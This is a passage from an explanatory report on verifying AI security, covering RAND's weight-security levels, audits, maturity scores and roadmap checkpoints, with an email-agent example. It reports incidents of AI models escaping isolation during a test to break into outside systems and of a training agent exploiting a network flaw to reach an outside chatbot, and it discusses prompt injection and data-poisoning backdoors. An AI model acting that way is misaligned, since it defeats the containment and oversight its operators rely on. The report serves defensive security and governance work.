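| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
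| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The controls were matched to attackers by expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A control usually went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop, and the experts then revised the lists over several rounds. For most attacks, they assumed that the victim was an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, so their scores don't estimate how often the attacks would succeed once the controls for SL3 or SL4 were in place.

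RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. It says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could be a serious obstacle to the most capable states.

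A developer with SL4 controls and no known theft in five years may have stopped attackers, never attracted them, or failed to notice them. A trial could in principle show whether the controls work, but it would need testers as good as a state intelligence service. Evidence from real attacks is also hard to get. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

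A count of security layers can overstate the protection they give. Eight layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would let through only 1 in 100 million if they failed independently. They would not fail independently if one administrator's password opened all eight, so an assessor should look for shared passwords, suppliers and staff before counting layers.

The levels cover only theft of the weights, and RAND leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection. The email agent's vendor could therefore reach SL4 and still sell a model that forwards the salary list to a stranger. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to the research ideas behind a model, again matching five levels to five classes of attacker. It lists 44 ways to steal such ideas, including a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A cap on outgoing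 data, which slows the theft of a terabyte of weights, doesn't stop someone from remembering an idea and repeating it elsewhere.

### Specifying the top level

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its planned outputs include a technical standard, a roadmap and working prototypes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

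Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. It describes the attacker much more concretely, as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state's infrastructure. The draft adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and concentrates on those that take years to prepare for, such as those covering buildings and chips.

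An inspector could directly check several of these requirements, including that the network holding the models has no connection to outside networks and that the weights stay in enclaves with a physical cap on outgoing data. Other requirements depend on unsolved problems, so a company could follow the draft on these points without knowing whether it had stopped the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect hostile content in incoming data, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a capable state. They also say that current AI chips fall short, partly because the manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

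The draft adapts American rules for buildings that hold classified information. It makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority, so an employee would decide whether the facility passes. An outside buyer or regulator would probably also want an independent assessment.

### Where developers stand today

Developers do not publicly state which of RAND's levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk by the task force's director on protecting data centres and model weights. The director personally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps some SL4 measures at the most advanced. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both estimates come from outside the companies.

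The companies' own policies use related scales. In 2025 Anthropic said that it had implemented its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security "generally aligned" with SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. Recommending a level as a target does not mean that the company has reached it.

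*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. Unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. Using a model is different from copying its weights, so this report alone doesn't refute an estimate of SL3 for the weights. It does suggest that a buyer should ask separately who can use a model and who can copy its weights.

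### From penetration tests to a census of practice

RAND asked experts which controls ought to stop an attacker, but another approach is to record what organisations do. *No Security Meter for AI*, a May 2026 paper from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, argues that software security moved towards this second approach over 30 years. The field began with penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break finished software from outside. Later, specialists analysed the source code, then the risks in the software's design, and eventually companies compared their whole security programmes using the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM).

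The institute thinks AI security in 2026 is about where software security was in 1998, with prompt injection in place of buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) and red-teaming in place of penetration tests. It considers AI benchmarks too narrow and too easily contaminated to measure security. It says that measuring security practices will "probably" work for AI as it did for software, and recommends good assurance processes in the meantime. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, called the paper a good report.

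BSIMM records which security activities organisations carry out, so a company can see which of its peers' activities it lacks. Black Duck says the model lists 128 activities, and its *BSIMM16 Report* covers 111 organisations. Black Duck also says that every activity is in the model because multiple organisations perform it, but its table of 121 firms from the previous edition includes one activity that only one firm performed and another that none did. Wide adoption is not evidence that an activity works, so even one that every firm performs may be useless.

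A census of current practice also sets a low standard in a young field. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37 per cent had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. A company could do better than most of its peers just by having such a process.

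### Does good practice prevent breaches?

The institute argues more convincingly against benchmarks than for measuring practice. To show that a list of practices works better, it would need evidence that organisations with better practices suffer fewer breaches, other things being equal, and the flaws in benchmarks don't provide that. *A Security Practices Evaluation Framework* describes the published evidence that software security practices are effective as limited. It proposes recording practices and security outcomes together so that researchers can look for correlations.

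All 30 enterprises in an early edition of BSIMM had a dedicated software security group, according to eWeek's *Secure Application Development Report Expands Security Framework*, so that edition cannot show whether having one helps. BSIMM was not built to answer that question. Gary McGraw, who co-wrote that edition and later co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, has advised Black Duck, which now publishes BSIMM. He knows the model well but has some stake in its reputation.

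A study of whether good security practices reduce breaches would have to be large. Suppose 10 per cent of companies with weak practices suffer a serious breach each year, and good practices lower this to 7 per cent. Researchers would need to follow about 1,350 companies in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If good practices halved the rate from 20 to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 200 in each group. The two groups would also have to be comparable. Large banks have better security programmes than small shops, but they attract more skilled attackers and notice more breaches, so a simple comparison might make good practices look harmful.

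The records are still useful because they show things that test attacks on the model cannot, such as who may change the agent's permissions and whether anyone is on duty at night. But the company has to judge for itself, by reasoning or by running a drill, whether a practice reduces its own risk.

### Why averages hide open doors

Maturity models usually turn an organisation's practices into scores. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes one that rates maturity from 0 to 3. Suppose an assessor uses such a scale to rate three controls on the email agent: the mail filter, the limits on what the agent may send, and the protection of the administrator account.

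| | Mail filter | Sending limits | Administrator account | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Company B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The means are equal, but anyone can log in as Company A's administrator and read all the mail. The excellent filter does not prevent this. RAND likewise says of its levels that extra investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another.

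The mean also depends on how the ranks are numbered. A 3 is better than a 2, but nobody has measured how much better, so the assessor could use any numbers that keep the ranks in the same order. If the assessor relabels the four ranks as 0, 1, 2 and 6, Company A averages 4 and Company B averages 2. With the labels 0, 1, 5 and 6, Company A still averages 4, but Company B averages 5. Which company has the higher average therefore depends on a choice of labels that has nothing to do with security.

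A better summary follows the attacker's routes. On each route, take the strongest control the attacker has to get past, then report the weakest route:

min over routes r of (max over controls c on r of s_c),

where s_c is the score of control c. Relabelling cannot change which system comes out ahead, because the formula uses only the order of the scores. Company A scores 0, since the administrator account is a route of its own. The formula ignores the extra protection from two middling controls on the same route, and it can't include a route that nobody has listed. It is still safer to publish all the scores beside the summary.

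In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) score controls from 0 to 3 using evidence such as configuration files and scan results, then use fixed rules to turn the scores into a level from 0 to 3 for how feasible each attack technique is. They stress that these levels are not probabilities. In one experiment on five open-source AI projects, they raised the scores of a selected group of controls to 3 and recalculated the results. A summary index of risk fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, a program for serving models, and from 324 to 266 for another project. The risk from the worst technique did not change, because the controls against it were outside the selected group, so the improvement would not have affected an attacker free to choose any technique.

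Huang and colleagues also proved by formal verification that their rules never rate an attack as more feasible because a control has improved. Two assessors who give the same scores will always get the same answer. However, people chose which controls count against which attacks, and the proof does not cover that choice, so both assessors could get the same wrong answer.

### Published grades

The same weaknesses affect the letter grades that outsiders give to AI companies and models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the domains. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in July, a C+. Its domain grades ranged from B+ for sharing information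 to D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI. Openness about products thus raised an overall grade that also covers readiness for catastrophe, so a reader who cares about only one of these needs the domain grades.

Even the separate grades are of little use to someone worried about stolen weights. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that official company reports are true. The index measures broader safety practices, so a C+ is not a security rating.

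*Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes A to F grades for more than 40 models, based on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. A company choosing a base model can look up the security grade separately, which is more useful than the overall grade. At launch, each model was tested with more than 200 adversarial prompts. If a model resisted 200 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. The grade covers only the model, so it can't reflect the permissions that the company later gives its agent.

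### What standards ask for

Standards mostly cover whether an organisation has suitable controls, and seldom how often attacks get through. NIST's *AI Research*, updated in August 2026, describes "control overlays" under development that adapt SP 800-53 to five uses of AI. One of these uses is a single AI agent, so that overlay would fit the email agent. NIST acknowledges that existing frameworks cannot comprehensively address several kinds of attack on machine learning, including attempts to extract a model or to learn what was in its training data. It is also building a testbed called Dioptra, where researchers can develop metrics for a model's weaknesses and for the effectiveness of defences. Because such metrics are still being developed, NIST is not yet in a position to require a particular score.

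European rules are binding but no more precise. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and protected against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" degree, but gives no number for this. Providers who breach their obligations may face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*). The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft standards that supply the technical detail. Another European body, ETSI, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025, which also tell organisations what to do but set no maximum attack success rate.

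Gekker and colleagues object to vague duties to "adequately protect" weights and want more specific standards. They propose that monitoring standards should specify detection delays, false positive rates and coverage that others can objectively verify. Standards should also spell out which controls each security level requires and how an organisation can check that it complies. For the email agent, a requirement might read: "Staff detect at least 90 per cent of test attacks of the listed kinds within ten minutes, with no more than 20 false alarms a day." Two auditors could measure this and compare results. The test would not measure attacks missing from the list, so someone would have to keep the list up to date.

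Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded it and hold equity. The paper discloses that its recommendations on standards and auditing could expand Irregular's market, and RAND told the independent reviewers about these interests before the review. Lahav also co-wrote RAND's security levels, when his company was called Pattern Labs. Readers have reason to be cautious about these authors' claims about how urgently the world needs more audits. The proposal for checkable properties is easier to accept, since a rival firm could measure the same detection delay and expose a false result.

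### What an audit can see

Requirements have little effect if nobody checks them. RAND studied compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health sectors and names verification as one of their four foundations, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and enforcement. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a test, which produces observations under particular conditions, from an audit, which judges whether all the available evidence supports a stated claim. The claims an auditor can judge depend on the access they have.

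| Access | What an auditor of the email agent can examine | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies and actions in response to test messages | Rare failures, and how staff run the system |
| White-box | Also the model's weights and internal computations | Backdoors that no scanner finds |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, logs and internal test results | Events that nobody recorded |

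An auditor with access to records can check some of the operating figures independently. If the agent's log lists 9,900 outgoing messages for a month and the mail server lists 10,000, the agent's log is at most 99 per cent complete for mail, whatever the company reported, and the auditor can ask what the other 100 messages were. The auditor can also check a random sample of changes to the agent's permissions. If all 60 changes in a sample have a proper approval, the share of all changes without one is probably below 5 per cent. The auditor still has to ask whether the approvers read the changes before approving them.

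Owotogbe and colleagues collected 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 per cent of the ratings expressed agreement. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, about components from outside suppliers, which matters to a company that bought its model. The survey shows what practitioners think a good audit should include, but nobody has yet evaluated whether audits that meet the requirements reach more accurate conclusions.

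Audit evidence also goes out of date when the model, the data or the conditions of use change, and some findings go out of date sooner than others. If the vendor replaces the base model in March, the results of January's attack tests no longer apply to the agent, but January's finding that two people must approve every change of permissions may still hold. An audit report is therefore more useful if it dates each finding and lists the changes that would require a new check.

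## Where should verification checkpoints sit in a roadmap?

The company with the email agent can learn a lot from an attack test or an audit, but the result only helps if it arrives before the company makes its decision. A verification checkpoint is a point in a roadmap at which someone tests a stated security claim against set criteria, with consequences that depend on the result. If the agent is due to start writing to customers on 1 June, an attack test in April can be a checkpoint, while the same test in July would only show what risk the company had already taken.

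### The parts of a checkpoint

A complete checkpoint has seven parts, filled in here for the decision to let the agent send mail.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Strangers who can only send mail make the agent send an unwanted message in fewer than 1 per cent of scenarios |
| Evidence | Server logs from an adaptive attack on the complete system |
| Threshold | At most one unwanted message |
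| Test budget | 473 scenarios, ten attempts at each |
| Assessor | An outside firm that does not report to the project's manager |
| Consequence of failure | The agent may write drafts but not send them |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as the model, its filters or its permissions change |

The company has to choose the threshold and the number of test scenarios together. The earlier rule for 95 per cent confidence requires 300 scenarios without a successful attack. An agent with a true attack success rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the permitted rate, would fail that test 26 per cent of the time. If the company allows one successful attack, it needs 473 scenarios for the same confidence, but this agent would fail only 8 per cent of the time. The extra 173 scenarios make needless delays less likely but do not strengthen the security claim.

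If nobody sets a threshold in advance, the assessor has to decide what counts as a pass after seeing the result. In late 2026 OpenAI called for shared rules that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each successive level of capability before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has left open which capability level would trigger it and what would count as a pass.

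An assessor also needs enough access to judge the claim. OpenAI announced in November that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", but none of them can read the company's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Where to put them

Most frontier developers already accept that they need more than one check. The UK government's early guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, asked companies to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the protections required at a threshold were missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation group METR, found that these policies share a commitment to testing during training, before deployment and after deployment. The reasons for testing at one point rather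 than another apply to small companies as well as large developers.

**Before a step that is hard to undo.** Let p be the chance that the system has a serious flaw and d the chance that the test finds it. If L_before is the cost of dealing with the flaw before the step and L_after the cost of dealing with it afterwards, the check saves on average

p · d · (L_after − L_before).

If a flaw has a 5 per cent chance of existing, the check has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, and fixing it costs €10,000 before the step and €200,000 after, the check is worth up to €7,600. For a step that is easy to reverse, the two costs are nearly equal and the check is worth almost nothing. The company can therefore let the agent label mail with little checking. Sending mail and fine-tuning warrant more, because the company cannot recall a contract sent to a competitor and the model may memorise what it reads.

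**A checkpoint should come after the evidence it needs can exist.** No one can measure how well a fine-tuned model resists attacks before it is fine-tuned, or how quickly staff notice a bad draft before they have worked with the agent. This rule often conflicts with the previous one, because some evidence appears only once the risky step has begun. Dividing the step resolves the conflict. For example, an agent that writes drafts for employees to send produces much of the evidence needed to assess an agent that sends mail itself, with much less risk.

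A test should finish early enough to leave time for a repair and a second test before the roadmap step that depends on it. If cleaning the data and fine-tuning again takes three weeks and repeating the attack takes one, the first test has to finish by 4 May for a launch on 1 June. A manager who gets a bad result on 30 May can only postpone the launch or launch the agent despite the result.

Checkpoints should also repeat after a trigger, the simplest of which is elapsed time. If weaknesses appear at random and every review finds all of them, a weakness stays open on average for half the interval T between reviews, or six months with yearly reviews. If each review finds only a share d of the open weaknesses, the average is T(1/d − 1/2), or 18 months with yearly reviews and d = 0.5.

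A company can also work out roughly how often to look. Suppose a review costs c and finds everything, λ new weaknesses appear each year, and each does h worth of damage per year while it is open. The yearly cost is then c/T + λhT/2, which is lowest at

T = √(2c / (λh)).

If a review costs €5,000, one new weakness appears each year and a weakness causes €20,000 of damage a month, the interval T is about two and a half months. The values of λ and h are guesses, but T depends on their square roots, so a guess four times too high for either one only halves the interval.

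Fixed expiry dates alone work badly when conditions change suddenly. Gemini 3.8 Flash's measured resistance fell from 73 to 34 per cent within weeks because a stronger attacking model had become available. A sensible expiry rule therefore also applies when the model or its likely attackers become more capable, when the system changes, or when an incident occurs.

OpenAI had two such events in the summer of 2026. In July, its models got past the controls that isolated them during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, the company found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's August paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as signs of growing risk. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training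 Pauses* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how OpenAI assessed workloads individually before letting them resume, and kept a significant number paused until it had moved them to better-protected environments. Many plans specify what stops work but not what restarts it, which leaves that decision to whoever is most eager to resume.

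### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The fullest press account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
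|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own behaviour, filters, monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | The model's own behaviour, filters, later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI orders its checkpoints by what it can know at each point. During training it does not yet trust the model to behave, so it keeps the model off the internet. Before staff may use the model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Reviewers then examine the alerts the model set off during staff use, which provide evidence for the release decision.

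The start of internal deployment, which the public doesn't see, may be the riskiest boundary in a roadmap. The model can then reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. A developer whose only serious check came just before public release would run it too late, after the model already had this access.

An incident on 20 September tested the research stage. An OpenAI agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of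 an order, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order. The job now also stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which is probably the more useful change.

These reviews require less than a full safety case, although people sometimes describe them as requiring one. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. But it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

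OpenAI also keeps the decision for itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one at "Critical" needs them during development too. The checkpoint therefore comes earlier for more dangerous models, which makes sense if a model could do harm before release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model at the "Critical" level in September.

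### Anthropic's dated goals

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The company grades its own progress and may change the goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of former goals, so readers can compare it with what the company later marked as done.

| Goal | Target date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
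| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no further goal followed |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to particular weights | 30 September 2026 | Met |
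| Build an automated attacker that matches or beats all bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The two goals that Anthropic marked as met in April were easy to verify but show little about security, because a company can start a project or finish a report without making any model harder to steal.

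The automated attacker is closer to a checkpoint. Anthropic compared it with people who had tried to break its biological weapons filters for rewards, using eight questions and three versions of the filters. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took one to two days, while the human contest took weeks to months. The 24 results are not independent, because the same eight questions recur, but the margin is wide. The comparison also suggests that the human contest made the filters look harder to break than they were.

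The third goal in the table was delayed but did not fail. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to free people for the list of improvements in the last row. Anthropic explained that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. The original project also included matching physical security, and in October Anthropic wrote that it had not focused on this part. Anthropic published its reasons, which are plausible, but a reader who saw only the word "completed" at the top of the entry would miss both changes.

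A test by attackers leaves less room for this. In 2012, the American defence research agency DARPA began High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, a programme of three 18-month phases to protect drones and other vehicles with formally verified software. Its hired attackers easily took over the original quadcopter. After the first phase, they had six weeks and the full source code but found no way into the rebuilt one. In a later test on an unmanned helicopter, they started with control of one part of its onboard computer but could not break out of it to reach the flight controls. The later result was stronger evidence of security because the attackers started from a better position.

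### Binding gates or graded goals?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to be closer to a set of gates. It linked capability levels to required protections, and the company committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment. It kept existing protections but moved RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to stop most state-backed groups, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

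In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund give the company's two main reasons for the change. First, if one developer stops while the others continue, less careful developers may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Second, the old gates gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or a pause.

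Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and an escape clause already let it lower its protections if competitors did not match them. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will copy only the weaker commitments, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

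Critics object to how much trust this requires. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and he sees little in it that is likely to bind the company in an important way. Later developments give him some support. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and had reached version 3.4 by July, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, list updated thresholds for two kinds of dangerous capability. A change may well be an improvement, but a threshold doesn't restrain a developer much if the developer can move it shortly before reaching it.

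The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't favour goals over gates as clearly as Anthropic suggests. The incentive problem arises because the same company measures the capability and bears the consequences, and an outside assessor could do the measuring. Anthropic had replied that no well-established organisations existed for broader external review. By November, however, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company, which he heads, had begun working with embedded evaluators.

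The argument about competitors is harder to answer. OpenAI's pauses in August and September, which lasted about two weeks and 11 days, show that a leading developer will sometimes stop on its own. Waiting for defences against state-backed thieves could take much longer. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants legislation on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. OpenAI also wants common rules, and in October its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to strengthen public bodies that can evaluate models before deployment. A gate that binds every developer would remove most of the competitive objection, at least among developers the law can reach.

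None of this excuses the company with the email agent. It can make its gates binding, because no reckless rival will take over its mailboxes if it delays the agent by a month. It can also let an agent that fails a gate go on writing drafts, a consequence small enough for managers to accept.

### Dates set by law

Lawmakers have so far set when developers must report, but have mostly let developers decide what counts as passing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Williams and Freund also mention quarterly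 reports on catastrophic risk.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it must report on a model's risks and safeguards when they put the model on the market, and must make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI applies these rules. The company reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revises them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk.

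Together, these rules use all the triggers described above, but they cover internal use less thoroughly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's legal risk process applies to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. The duties fall on the vendor of the base model. The company with the email agent can repeat its own tests when the vendor issues a report, but the report will not cover the company's mail server.

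### Five checkpoints for the email agent

The company could put its own checkpoints at the points where the agent gains something that is hard to take back.

| Checkpoint | Metric | Threshold | If the agent fails | What the threshold rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Most training messages from any one outside sender | 25 | Remove the excess before fine-tuning | Evidence for the order of magnitude, judgement for the margin |
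| Fine-tuned model | Share of 200 scenarios in which an adaptive attacker causes a harmful action within 64 attempts | 10% | Retrain, or use the base model | Evidence that it is attainable, judgement that it is low enough |
| Staff trial | Planted bad drafts that employees refuse to send | 45 of 50 | Give each employee fewer drafts and repeat | Judgement |
| Permission to send | Scenarios in which the complete system sends an unwanted message | At most 1 of 473 | Drafts only | Comparison with the staff trial |
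| | Listed files that leave without a signature | None | Drafts only | Logic |
| Yearly or post-change review | The attack tests again, with the strongest attacker available | As before | Permission to send ends | Evidence for the triggers, judgement for the year |

**Data intake.** With a limit of 25 messages per sender, an attacker would need at least ten addresses to place the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Other backdoors may take a different number, and the tenfold margin is the company's own choice. The check belongs at intake because deleting a message from the archive takes seconds, while removing its influence from a trained model requires retraining.

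**Fine-tuned model.** The best agent in the tests by Chen and colleagues scored 7.9 per cent on a similar measure, so every agent in that study would have failed a limit of 1 per cent. At least one model has met a limit of 10 per cent, but that doesn't make the limit safe. An agent that just passes on 200 scenarios could have a true rate of almost 15 per cent. The company accepts this only because the agent can't send anything yet.

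In the **staff trial**, employees use the agent for real work, but they read each draft and send it themselves. The testers slip in 50 drafts with a wrong recipient or a file that should not leave the company. No study establishes that 90 per cent is the right share for employees to catch, but the company can measure how the share changes with the number of drafts a person reads each day, and set the workload accordingly.

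The trial should also include drills in which staff have to notice an attack and cut off the agent. If the longest of 20 drills takes 12 minutes and conditions stay the same, the chance that the next one takes longer is 1 in 21. The company can then hold all outgoing mail on the server for 15 minutes. This delay is based on measurements of the whole process from attack to shutdown, which was the slow part in OpenAI's September incident.

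**Permission to send.** The limit of about 1 per cent is based on the current arrangement, in which employees review the agent's drafts. If attackers cause a bad draft in 10 per cent of scenarios and employees miss 10 per cent of bad drafts, an unwanted message gets out in about 1 per cent of scenarios. An agent that sends its own mail, with filters and the holding period replacing employee review, should do no worse. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the model and the employees fail independently. A well-written fraud may fool both, so the true figure for the trial could be higher, and the company should check the estimate against the trial's results.

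The rule on listed files needs a harsher test. The testers replace the model with a simple program that obeys every instruction it finds in a message, much as DARPA's attackers started from inside the helicopter. The surrounding software should still stop every listed file that lacks an employee's signature. A single failure is enough reason to refuse permission, because it disproves the claim that the software blocks such files whatever the model does. The company can grant permission in steps, starting with mail to colleagues and then adding customers who have written first.

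**Yearly or post-change review.** The yearly interval is only a convenience. By the formula above, a cheap automated attack test might be worth running every two or three months, with the full review once a year. The company should also repeat the tests when the vendor changes the base model, when the agent gets a new tool, after any incident, and when a much stronger attacking model comes out. If the company rents the model, the vendor may change it without notice, so staff can send the same 50 questions every night and investigate any sudden change in the answers.

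The consequence of missing a review matters as much as the review's date. If the agent keeps its permission until someone withdraws it, a forgotten review can make a one-year approval permanent. The company can instead set the agent's access to the mail server to expire at the end of the review date, so that if the review is missed, the agent can still write drafts but cannot send them.

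## How can a system pass a checkpoint and still be insecure?

Suppose 1,000 companies submit email agents to the same checkpoint, and 300 of the agents are insecure. The test catches 60 per cent of the insecure agents and passes 95 per cent of the secure ones. It then passes 120 insecure agents and 665 secure ones, so about 15 per cent of the agents that pass are insecure. In general, the insecure share of the passes is

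b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + (1 − b)s),

where b is the share of candidates that are insecure, d is the catch rate (the share of insecure candidates that fail the test), and s is the share of secure candidates that pass.

A buyer seldom knows the catch rate, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Catch rate | Insecure share of the agents that pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 5% | 30% |

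In the last row, insecure agents pass as often as secure ones, so a pass gives the buyer no information.

If the catch rate is equally likely to be 90 or 30 per cent, a single pass still leaves a 15 per cent chance that the agent is insecure, because that chance depends only on the average catch rate, which is 60 per cent. The uncertainty matters when the company repeats the test. Two independent passes would lower the chance to about 7 per cent if the catch rate were known to be 60 per cent, but they lower it only to 11 per cent when the rate is uncertain, because a test that is poor the first time is also poor the second time.

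### Tests that measure something else

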